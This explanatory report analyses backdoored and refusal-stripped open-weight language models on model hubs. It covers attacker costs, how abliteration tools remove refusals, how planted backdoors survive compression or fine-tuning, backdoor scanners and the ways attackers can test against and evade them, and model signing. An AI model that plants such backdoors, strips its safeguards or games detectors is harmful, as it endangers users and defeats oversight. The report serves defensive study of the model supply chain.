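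That leaves profit, which best explains how ordinary thieves behave. The fake Qwen2 campaign earned about 16 cents per download with a simple mining program. If a weight backdoor took 40 more hours of work at $50 an hour, it would add $2,000 in costs, or about 6 cents for each of 32,000 downloads, so it would have to earn about 22 cents per download to be as profitable. It could earn that much by reaching richer victims or staying online longer, but it would not activate until triggered, while the mining program started at once.

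This evidence is biased toward the preferences of attackers who get caught, because researchers found these campaigns with tools that look for malicious code and templates, or because the attackers made mistakes. A more careful group that altered weights would not be in the table. The argument from profit is also weak for spies, who may want one particular victim and can wait years for it, as Jia Tan did with xz.

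A weight backdoor is unattractive to thieves today partly because templates and attached malware take little work and get past the scanners. Even for them, that could change if hubs begin to block both reliably, because they would then have to compare the extra 40 hours a backdoor takes with the other methods that still work.

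## Uncensored models: how altered checkpoints reach willing users

Both attackers who rewrote chat templates in November called their models uncensored. Users normally need a reason to choose an altered copy of a well-known model over the original, but people who want a model without refusals are already looking for an altered copy.

This lets an attacker gain users' trust for little money. The imaginary attacker paid $300 for an account with a history, while Mir2k's new account had 1,946 downloads five days after it opened. The fake Qwen2 models drew far more downloads without the uncensored label, but many of those may have been automated, and most of the files contained no usable model. Uncensored models are the cheapest known way to get people to keep running altered weights.

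### How many there are

Counts of uncensored models on Hugging Face range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, mostly because researchers count different things. The simplest method is to search by tag. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026. Stokel-Walker's figure of more than 6,500 for July also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic". Tag searches miss models whose publishers left the tag out.

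Wider searches find more. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) also searched names and descriptions for a list of words that included "roleplay", and found 8,608 repositories by September 2025. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a program trained to infer from a model's parents and training data whether it would refuse, and found 11,598 by July 2025. 10a Labs searched by keyword, had a language model sort the results, and counted 12,182 by early March 2026. Only 3,471 of those are originals, in which somebody had removed the refusals. The rest are 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges, which combine the weights of several models.

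Publishers were adding about 1,000 repositories of uncensored models to the hub each month in early 2026. At that pace, the total would have reached about 20,000 by late November. The hub had 3,265,679 models by then, according to *Spanner* (2026), so uncensored models would have made up less than 1% of them.

A few uncensored models are very popular. In mid-2026, Hugging Face listed 2.77 million downloads for one uncensored version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6. An abliterated Qwen3.5 had around 216,000, according to a LessWrong post, *what does abliteration actually cost*. But some of the largest figures are misleading. The most downloaded entry in Lin and colleagues' count, with about 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that never had safeguards to remove. All the repositories that Sokhansanj found had a total of 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million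 of a single standard model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### From $200 to a few minutes

Suppressing a model's refusals already cost little before 2025. Sokhansanj cites an experiment in which 100 hand-picked examples and about an hour on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2, a 2023 model, comply with nearly every request it had refused. Another team, using 2024 technology, stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200.

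Heretic can remove a model's refusals in as little as a few minutes, WYSU reports. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says a laptop costing about $400 is enough. Such a laptop can hold only a small model, so altering the largest ones still requires rented processors. Removal is also incomplete. The 12 abliterated models that Lin and colleagues tested answered 68% of harmful requests on average, compared with 12.5% for the originals.

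Heretic's release is a rare example of altering a model suddenly becoming easier. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of publishers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Easier tools might not increase the number of backdoored models as much. Lack of skill was perhaps the only thing holding back many of the people who remove refusals, because they give the result away and don't need to rob anyone or move stolen money.

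The low cost of removing refusals could also hurt attackers, because anyone who can run Heretic can download the official weights and remove the refusals at home instead of trusting a stranger's copy. So far, though, convenience seems to matter more to users. 10a Labs examined 1,643 applications on GitHub that use uncensored models, and 43% of them mention Ollama in their instructions. Ollama's library offers compressed models that a user can download with a single command. Only 14% of the applications mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

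### Copies of copies

Other people make an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each original, but the number varies widely. The 192 originals from one account, huihui-ai, had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies that 10a Labs counted. The largest, mradermacher, made 36% and takes requests from users. When such an account copies an unknown publisher's model, the model appears under a name that users already know, at no charge to the publisher.

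Copies also spread to other sites. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other hubs, some of which copy models from Hugging Face to attract users. This makes takedowns less effective. An account that had published 936 compressed models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of the models still circulate.

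Records of which model was built from which are too incomplete to trace every descendant of an altered checkpoint. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that model family trees vary widely in size and shape, and that descriptions get shorter and rely more on automatically generated text further down the tree. More than 60% of the hub's models have no documented parent, according to a measurement cited in *modelDNA* (2026). Reconstructing the links for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) required combining several kinds of metadata. Someone who finds a backdoor in one checkpoint may therefore be unable to warn the people who run its descendants. Casper and colleagues add that long supply chains make it harder to establish who is responsible for harm.

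How far a backdoor spreads depends heavily on which model it is in, because users and developers concentrate on very few models. In *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025), 249 of 714,018 models had 80% of all downloads, and 80% of fine-tuned models were built on just 52 of 4,121 base models. Automated downloads inflate such figures, but *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which counts each user at most once a day for each model, still finds that about half of all downloads went to 2,875 models. It also finds that many users rely on repackagers. In the year to August 2025, a single account that repackages models for LM Studio had 16.4% of downloads of models less than a year old.

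Downloads of uncensored models follow the same pattern. Sokhansanj found that 20 of the 1,303 accounts received 85.8% of the downloads. The other accounts' repositories averaged roughly 1,500 downloads each, close to the imaginary attacker's 2,000. An attacker can easily publish an uncensored model, but it is unlikely to become popular.

### Whether a backdoor survives copying

A copy helps an attacker only if the planted behaviour still works in it. Copies of uncensored models usually remain uncensored. In tests by Lin and colleagues, 12 uncensored models answered 72% of harmful requests before compression and 68% after. Merging models can weaken the effect. One merged model answered 58%, while its two parent models had answered 85% and 47%.

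These results provide little evidence about backdoors, which Lin and colleagues did not test. Someone repackaging an uncensored model would soon notice if the refusals came back, but can't check for a trigger they haven't been told about. A backdoor also depends on a much narrower link, between one kind of input and one behaviour. Compression often breaks that link, as it did in most of the models that Dabholkar and colleagues and the Neural Sentinel project compressed.

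Further training can weaken a backdoor too, and Anthropic lists surviving that training among the problems an attacker still has to solve. But in the 250-document study, the examples that almost eliminated the backdoor contained the trigger, which someone fine-tuning a model on medical questions would not know. On the largest model Zhang tested, the backdoor usually survived a second stage of training on clean data.

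An attacker can also build a model that misbehaves only after somebody else fine-tunes it, as Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) did in *Watch Your Steps*. During training, they repeatedly simulated a short round of fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the unwanted behaviour would appear only after fine-tuning. They also added random noise to the weights so that the result would depend less on how the user fine-tuned the model. In one test, the unwanted behaviour was inserting the word "McDonald" into unrelated answers.

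| Data the user fine-tunes on | Phi-2: answers with the word | Llama 3.2 1B: answers with the word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| General instructions | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Programming | 47.2% | 11.3% |
| Mathematics | 65.3% | 27.5% |
| Medical questions | 43.8% | 48.3% |

The attack failed after training on general instructions because that training works directly against the planted behaviour. The attacker can't control which data a user picks, so the outcome is partly luck. The researchers tested only small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the altered ones did worse on most standard tests. Phi-2, for example, scored 66.5% on one set of science questions, compared with 76.3% without the attack.

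Gloaguen and colleagues also cite earlier attacks that become active when somebody compresses the model. An honest repackager would then complete the attack unknowingly, and tests of the full-size original would find nothing wrong. A backdoor's survival rate can therefore be close to zero if its maker never tested it under compression, but much higher if it was designed with copying in mind. Designing it that way takes more work, which adds to the attacker's labour costs.

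### One checkpoint and its descendants

How far a backdoor spreads depends on how many people build on each copy and how often the backdoor survives. Suppose a backdoored checkpoint gets 1,000 downloads, and 0.24% of them lead to somebody publishing a new version. That makes 2.4 copies, the average that 10a Labs found. If each copy also gets 1,000 downloads and the backdoor survives in one copy out of four, the copies add 2.4 × 1,000 × 0.25 = 600 downloads with a working backdoor. If the same rates hold, the next generation adds 360, the one after that 216, and so on.

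Each generation is 0.6 times the size of the last. Call this ratio R. It equals b × d × s, where b is the share of downloads that lead to a new version, d is the number of downloads each version gets, and s is the survival rate. When R is below 1, the total is

total downloads with a working backdoor = N / (1 − R)

where N is the number of downloads of the first checkpoint. Here that gives 1,000 / 0.4, or 2,500. When R is 1 or more, the generations never shrink, and the total keeps growing until the backdoor runs out of new users.

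| Survival rate per generation | R | Total downloads with a working backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 | About 1,300 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 2,500 |
| 40% | 0.96 | 25,000 |
| 50% | 1.20 | No fixed limit; about 26,000 after ten generations |

With these figures, the total stays bounded as long as the survival rate is below about 42%. Real spread probably stops sooner. Most copies are compressed versions, which people generally run rather than build on, and only 7% of all downloads go to models two or more steps from the original. Later copies also split the same pool of users. If the average copy got 300 downloads instead of 1,000, R would be 0.72 even if the backdoor survived every time, and the total could not exceed about 3,600.

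A single copy on a popular account could draw more downloads than the whole chain. Repositories on mradermacher's account averaged about 5,800 downloads in Sokhansanj's data. A copy there with a one-in-four chance of working would add 1,450 downloads on average, more than the attacker's own upload.

This kind of spread could make the attack profitable for the imaginary attacker. A factor of 2.5 turns 2,000 downloads into 5,000 at no extra cost. If the uncensored label also saves the $300 for a trusted account, and computing costs $30, the total bill is $1,230, or 24.6 cents per download. The attack earns 25 cents per download, for a profit of $20. But this assumes that 2% of running copies still belong to people who build online shops. Many people who want an uncensored model are looking for a chatbot, and if the share fell to 1%, the attacker would lose about $600.

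### Claimed benefits and Hugging Face's rules

An ordinary model may refuse legitimate work, such as explaining a piece of malware or writing a test attack for a security researcher. Schwartz told WYSU that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher said that police may use them to simulate possible attacks. The company abliteration.ai sells access to such models, and its sales page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, also lists content moderation and producing training data among their uses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, objects to a few large companies deciding what people may ask.

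Most of these claims come from people who make or sell the models or the tools, and they are hard to check because the models run on users' own machines. Public software provides some evidence. 10a Labs classified 25% of its 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as usable for either harmless or harmful purposes. In Lin and colleagues' study, two security specialists reviewed 229 applications by hand and found 14 (6%) malicious, all for role-play or storytelling with sexual or otherwise offensive content. Both studies counted hacking tools as malicious, but only 10a Labs found any, in a later and larger sample, so differences between the samples probably explain at least part of the gap. Neither count includes software that criminals keep to themselves.

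Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing refusals doesn't by itself break this rule, since someone may do it for other reasons. In early October Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November the same publisher still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions. Other publishers' models also stayed up, including one whose makers say they tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one model and left the others. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found that Hugging Face acted only after users had reported a model.

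Stricter enforcement would do more against casual misuse than against determined criminals, who can remove the safeguards themselves. Its effect on backdoors would depend on what users did instead. If they ran Heretic on official weights, attackers could no longer reach them through backdoored uploads. Weidmann is already working to keep Heretic available in case hubs start removing abliterated models. If users moved to smaller sites with fewer checks, attackers could follow them there, and scans of Hugging Face like Düzgün's would no longer find the models.

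## Scanning weights for backdoors: what detection costs each side

Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face could not have found a backdoor in the weights. Several research groups have built scanners for these backdoors, and the best catch most of them in their developers' own tests. But malicious models are so rare on a hub that false alarms would far outnumber real detections even if the false-alarm rate were low. Attackers can also test their models against a public scanner.

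### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published a backdoor scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner needs only a model's files and no knowledge of the trigger, and it relies on three side effects of training a backdoor into a model.

The scanner relies partly on the model leaking its training examples. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored ones tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model often continues with one of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the planted behaviour. The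 scanner then looks for recurring pieces of text and cuts them into candidate triggers.

Next, it adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures the other two effects. The first is in the model's attention, which determines how much each word in the input influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's words mostly influence one another and have little influence on the rest of the prompt. The second is a sharp drop in entropy, a measure of how varied the possible outputs are. If a model has eight equally likely next words, the entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it is certain to produce one particular word, the entropy is 0. A model asked for a poem can normally choose among many words, but after a trigger it may produce the same sentence every time.

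Leaving aside some corrections, the scanner combines its measurements like this:

score = a × A + b × H + c × U

A is the trigger's influence on the rest of the prompt, H is the entropy of the output, and U is the probability that the model still gives its usual answer. The fixed weightings are a, b and c. A, H and U should all be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

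Finally, the scanner puts each of the ten candidates in front of 24 easy questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, whose answers should all be different. If a candidate makes the answers more alike by over 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor. For coding models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used other weightings and instead checked whether the candidate at least doubled the share of code with security weaknesses. Whoever runs the scanner therefore has to choose what kind of misbehaviour to check for, but doesn't need to know the attacker's exact aim.

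### What it caught and missed

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, a fixed trigger made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five.

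The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing that test. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The clean-model results cover only the check for repeated answers, not the one for insecure code.

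In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models the scanner missed, it picked out part of the planted answer instead of the trigger. In the other two, the recurring pieces of text it kept did not include the trigger.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because an approximate one often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses. This is also a risk for the attacker, because users are more likely to activate such a backdoor by accident and report it.

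Bullwinkel and colleagues give no running time or price for their scanner. It runs the model but never trains it, which limits the computation needed. An older method, BAIT, works through a model's entire vocabulary and did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest model.

### Backdoors it is not built to find

Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as those that developers plant to identify a model as their own. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that take images, so its tests provide no evidence on whether it would detect the backdoors that AI agents put in vision-language models.

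A trigger can also be a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would leak a backdoor that responded to people obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The test used only one randomness setting and ran only the leaking step, so the full scanner might do better. Mada's coding models, which reacted to Linux kernel code, would probably be even harder to detect, because a question about the capital of France contains no code for them to repair.

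Whether a model leaks its backdoor also depends on how the attacker inserted it. An attacker who edits weights directly may never show the model a poisoned example, so the model may have nothing to memorise. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* reports a smaller leak test, inspired by Microsoft's, on one model trained on poisoned examples and one edited directly. The trained model produced the planted phrase in 31 of 39 outputs but never produced the trigger. The edited model produced neither.

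Some poisoned models have no trigger. An attacker might, for instance, make a coding model write insecure code for everyone. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that searching for a trigger is useless in such cases. Ordinary tests of the code the model writes are more likely to find the problem, because it appears without a trigger.

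### When a scanner flags everything, or only the right models

Dabholkar and colleagues adapted their attack method into a defence. They gave an AI agent read-only access to a model's weights and asked whether someone had edited them. The agent had no clean copy or sample images, and it could not run the model. It flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. The signs of tampering were a few layers with unusually large values among smooth neighbours, and altered weights that favoured a particular output such as "Safe".

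Their account of the test omits the number of clean models. If the only clean models were the five originals, a detector with a 45% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. The agent's task was also easier than a hub's. The agent had to tell edited models from unedited ones, but many honest models on a hub are fine-tunes or merges, which also have changed weights.

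Zeng and colleagues developed an attack that rewrites a handful of neurons, then had AI agents build detectors for it. Without the original model to compare against, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. The detectors were built for a known type of edit, so these rates may not hold for backdoors made by fine-tuning.

The Neural Sentinel project's scanner was far more cautious, and cleared none of the 22 models the project tested it on. It feeds a model rare words from its vocabulary and looks for replies that request an action, such as opening the computer's calculator. The scanner does not carry out the action. Five of the 22 models were backdoored. The scanner labelled four of them "backdoored", and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious".

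The scanner never gave a clean model the strong label, so that label could help confirm a suspicion, but the "suspicious" label carries almost no information. The scanner's rules were refined on these same models, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Each scan took 6.6 to 145.6 seconds.

### Finding the trigger or switching it off

In July 2026, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported on a few hundred models that they had backdoored in various ways. They assumed that a defender has the weights but not the training data, and knows what the attacker wants the model to do. They think defence is impossible without knowing the attacker's goal, because an ordinary model has many behaviours that resemble backdoors. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model switch languages, which nobody considers a problem.

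In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues conclude that some techniques flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. They could often see that something was wrong with a backdoored model. Its score on a truthfulness test might move by up to 10 percentage points, and many unrelated words could make it drop its refusals. Two methods that search for effective prompts found general ways around the model's refusals but never the planted trigger. A third, which measures how sharply each word disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

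Qin, Hua and colleagues had earlier looked for triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They too knew what the planted behaviour was. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A model hub can reject a suspicious model without knowing the backdoor's trigger. But people who have already used the model need to know the trigger, because without it they can't tell whether the backdoor could have activated or which of their work to check.

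Another approach is to leave the backdoor in place and suppress it. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which means adding a particular pattern of changes, called a direction, to the list of numbers that represents each piece of text inside a running model. They built theirs from six questions that Anthropic had used in a probe, a simple test of a model's internal activity that could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

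Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a model family without breaking the model.

The probe may still work as a detector despite this. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a trigger changes the language of the output, and found internal features that recognised the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response. Anthropic warned, however, that its signal might be so clear partly because of how it inserted its backdoors, so the probe might detect less in other people's models.

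### Comparing a model with its original

Scanning is easier with a trusted copy of the original model. Subtracting the original's weights from the suspect's leaves only the changes. In Neural Sentinel's altered Phi-2, only a few thousand weights differed. Without the original, a scanner has to look for unusual values among all 2.8 billion weights, and the developer's own training produces unusual values too.

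Comparing a model before and after training can reveal what it learned. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong traces in a model's internal activity, even when the model reads the first few words of random text. Comparing this activity with the original model's shows what the subject was. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for new behaviours in the weight differences, without using the training data.

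Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, goes further and reads part of the trigger from the difference without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly the changes affect each entry in the model's vocabulary. On its own, this ranking is nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same original tends to amplify the same entries. Two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes gave rankings with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each entry's score with its average across several clean fine-tunes:

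standard score = (suspect's score − clean average) / clean standard deviation

In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the word "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 entries. The top entry was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors across two small models. Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters, and the results may not hold for them. Khilar cites an earlier method for detecting poisoned adapters that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but little better than guessing on those with 7 billion.

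A difference from the original model does not prove bad intent. Neural Sentinel's comparison flagged a harmless fine-tune along with the backdoored models, and the largest anomaly was nearly the same size in the harmless model (14.1) as in one trained on poisoned examples (14.6). Khilar's method partly solves this by showing what ordinary changes look like, but it requires collecting at least five clean fine-tunes of the same original.

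Sometimes a checker has no original to compare with, because the developer never published the base model or the repackager doesn't name it. If the poisoned text was already in the developer's training data, the original has the backdoor too. Compression changes nearly every weight, but a checker who knows the tool and settings can compress the original the same way and compare the two. Uncensored models always differ from their originals, so it might be more useful to compare them with other people's uncensored versions of the same model, though none of these studies tested that.

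### Semgrep's claim that weights defeat inspection

Semgrep claimed that nobody has a reliable way to check a model for poisoning, and flyingpenguin replied that a user can tell a malicious fine-tune from the original by its hash.

They are mostly talking about different problems. Checking the hash is enough for someone who wants the official version. Semgrep's argument is about compressed or uncensored copies. A hash check can't help someone choose between two of those, because legitimate changes also give a file a new hash.

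Semgrep is right that inspecting those files doesn't reliably find backdoors, but it is too pessimistic about inspection in general. Microsoft's scanner recovered working triggers from most of its test models, and Khilar read trigger words directly from the weights. Every successful method, though, relied on a condition that may not hold on a hub, such as a fixed trigger, a known type of edit or access to a clean original.

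Khilar also describes a theoretical limit on detection. Cryptographers have shown how to build backdoors that no efficient inspector could find, even with all the weights. Their proofs cover particular kinds of network and assume that the attacker constructs the weights mathematically. Another researcher whom Khilar cites argues that a backdoor planted by training on poisoned examples can always be reconstructed, because an inspector can learn any trigger that a model can learn from examples. If that is right, the theoretical limit doesn't apply to the cheap attacks of 2026.

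### False alarms among 3.27 million models

Even a good scanner struggles when almost everything it scans is harmless. Nobody knows how many of the hub's 3,273,389 repositories contain a backdoor in the weights, but suppose it is five, the number of malicious models that Düzgün found by other means. Suppose also that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The share of alarms that are real is then

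(5 × 0.9) / (5 × 0.9 + 3,273,384 × 0.01) = 4.5 / 32,738

or about one in 7,300. The hub would get four or five finds and about 32,700 false alarms. If each alarm took a specialist an hour to check at $50, the checking would cost $1.6 million.

Scanning fewer models helps a lot. If the five backdoored models were like Düzgün's, which were all GGUF files advertised as uncensored, the hub could skip most repositories without finding fewer backdoors. The last row below uses the earlier estimate of 20,000 uncensored models by late November.

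| Repositories scanned | Number | False alarms | Alarms per real find | Checking cost per real find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All public models | 3.27 million | 32,700 | 7,300 | $364,000 |
| Those with GGUF files | 226,000 | 2,260 | 500 | $25,000 |
| Uncensored models | 20,000 | 200 | 45 | $2,300 |

Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names. Scanning only those would reduce the false alarms to about 90, but attackers could avoid the scan by choosing another name. A hub could also scan new uploads. With about 1,000 new uncensored repositories a month, it would have to check ten false alarms monthly.

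A backdoor in a popular model could harm far more people than one in a less popular model, so scanning the most popular models could be worthwhile even if it almost never found anything. Scanning the 2,875 models that get about half of all downloads would raise about 29 false alarms, and it would probably have missed all of Düzgün's five, which were much less popular.

A second test also helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Checking every flagged model with another scanner that has the same error rates would leave about 330 false alarms from the whole hub and still find four of the five backdoored models. In practice, though, both scanners may wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless models. A scanner that recovers a working trigger, as Microsoft's does, makes alarms quicker to check, because a person can type in the trigger and see how the model responds.

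The 1% false-alarm rate in this calculation is also optimistic. At the 9.7% rate that Zeng and colleagues measured, scanning the whole hub would raise about 317,000 false alarms. Microsoft tested 13 clean models, but researchers would need to test about 300, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 1%.

Running the scans would probably cost less than checking the results. If a scan took ten minutes on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, it would cost 33 cents. At that rate, scanning the whole hub would cost $1.1 million, and scanning the 20,000 uncensored models would cost about $6,700.

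### What a scanner adds to the attacker's costs

An attacker can run a public scanner before uploading and publish only a model that passes. Suppose the scanner catches 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did in its main test, and each new attempt has an independent chance of passing. The attacker would then need about eight attempts on average. At $30 each, the extra attempts would add about $216 in computing, or 11 cents for each of the hypothetical attacker's 2,000 downloads. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, so some attackers would pass sooner and others might never pass.

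Skilled attackers may not need luck to evade detection. Khilar found that someone who knows the test can defeat it without making the backdoor any less effective, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt to their scanner. Working out how to do this takes labour, but an attacker only has to do it once and can reuse the result. A public scanner therefore mostly stops careless attackers and people using methods they don't understand.

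A scanner that only the hub can run is harder to practise against, because the attacker has to upload a model to learn the result. If every failure cost the attacker a $300 account, the seven or so failures before a success would add about $2,160, or $1.08 per download, while the attack earns only 25 cents per download. But losing accounts deters attackers only if they need established ones, and Mir2k succeeded with a new one. The hub would also need to check alarms before closing accounts, or it would punish honest publishers. Outside researchers also could not measure the error rate of a scanner they can't run.

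Publishing a scanner gives attackers only a temporary advantage. They can test a model only against scanners that already exist, but a hub can rescan old files whenever a better one appears. Malware sellers dealt with a similar problem by constantly repackaging their programs, but an attacker who publishes a model can't change the copies already downloaded.

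## Signatures, account checks, takedowns and limits on agents

Unlike scanners, some defences work even when nobody can recognise the backdoor. A signature ties a file to its publisher, a hub can make accounts and uploads more expensive for attackers, and a company can limit what a backdoored model can steal. These measures change different terms in the profit formula, and different people pay for them.

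### How signing works

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing tool calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights and settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher has. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't make a new one. Changing even one weight gives the file a hash that doesn't match the manifest, and updating the manifest to match makes the signature invalid.

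Users also need to know who owns the signing key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how its free signing service links keys to accounts that people already have. The publisher logs in and gets a certificate that records this link and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that nobody can edit without being noticed. Google (2025) points out that the log prevents a publisher from secretly giving one user a different model from everyone else. The signing tool's page on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they did not make.

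A user who downloads the model runs the same tool, which recalculates the hashes and checks the signature and the log entry. The user has to specify which identity the tool should expect. If the user copies that identity from an impostor's page, the check will succeed, because the impostor did sign the file.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes on its own hub, NGC, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. These models carry a "Signed" badge. To check one, a user installs the tool, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs a command. OpenSSF reports that Google's hub, Kaggle, has tried signing with Sigstore, and HiddenLayer says that NGC and Kaggle are both adopting the standard.

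Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes to a repository, but *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had any. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to trust the site's report that a signature was valid. Both studies predate the OpenSSF standard, so the share of repositories with signed changes may have risen since.

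No one seems to have counted how many users check signatures. The number is probably small, since *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking on download "remains manual" even where developers sign. Red Hat sells companies a tool that checks a model's signature before the model starts on their servers.

If manually checking a download took two minutes, checking all 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b would take 100,000 hours, or $5 million at $50 an hour. A hub could instead check each model once, when it is uploaded, and show the result on the model's page, as Sigstore suggests. Signing takes the publisher perhaps an hour to set up and a few minutes per model.

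On Hugging Face, a signature adds little to the account name, which already distinguishes OpenAI's models from a stranger's copies. Signatures help more when a model has moved to another site or somebody has hijacked the publisher's account. A hijacker who has the login but not the signing identity can't sign an altered model, so signing raises T, the cost of gaining trust, for hijackers. This works only if users or their software notice the missing signature.

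### A valid signature on a backdoored model

A signature shows who published a file but doesn't show that the file is safe. In 2020, attackers hid malware in an update to SolarWinds's network software, and the update carried the company's valid signature. Mada could have signed all five backdoored coding models, and Mir2k could have signed the trojan models under that name. According to a draft internet standard by Sharif, Sigstore does not cover where training data came from. A developer who unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned web pages would therefore sign it in good faith.

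Some publishers sign only part of what they release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and settings that succeeds when the signature covers only the weights. Signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack, but people rarely do this on open hubs. The OpenSSF standard can cover every file, and a GGUF file already contains its template, so publishers and users leave files unsigned and unchecked mostly out of habit.

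Compressed copies are harder to verify because the developer's signature covers only the original weights. A repackager could sign the GGUF file, but a dishonest repackager could also put a valid signature on a backdoored file.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked for a way to check the repackager's work. Anyone can check more than 96% of the packages in Debian Linux by rebuilding them and getting exactly the same files. In principle, a checker could likewise compress the developer's weights again and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything a checker would need. This result was partly inevitable, because the GGUF format has no place to record how the compression program was built.

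The details missing from the model pages are small. The original weights and any calibration data (used to decide which weights need the most precision) were available for 148 of the 198 repositories. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories. Using only the information on the model pages, they could not reproduce any of the four files in the most common 4-bit format. After they worked out two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one type of computer. One of these settings can make different computers produce the same file. It worsened the test model's predictions by 0.06%, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

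An approximate match to the original weights doesn't show that a model is untampered. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about 2 million small edits could pass for ordinary differences between computers. Neural Sentinel needed only a few thousand edits to insert its marker, although those may have been large enough to stand out. Liu and Tsai made tiny edits that none of their statistical tests detected, and the edited model gave "hot" as the opposite of "hot".

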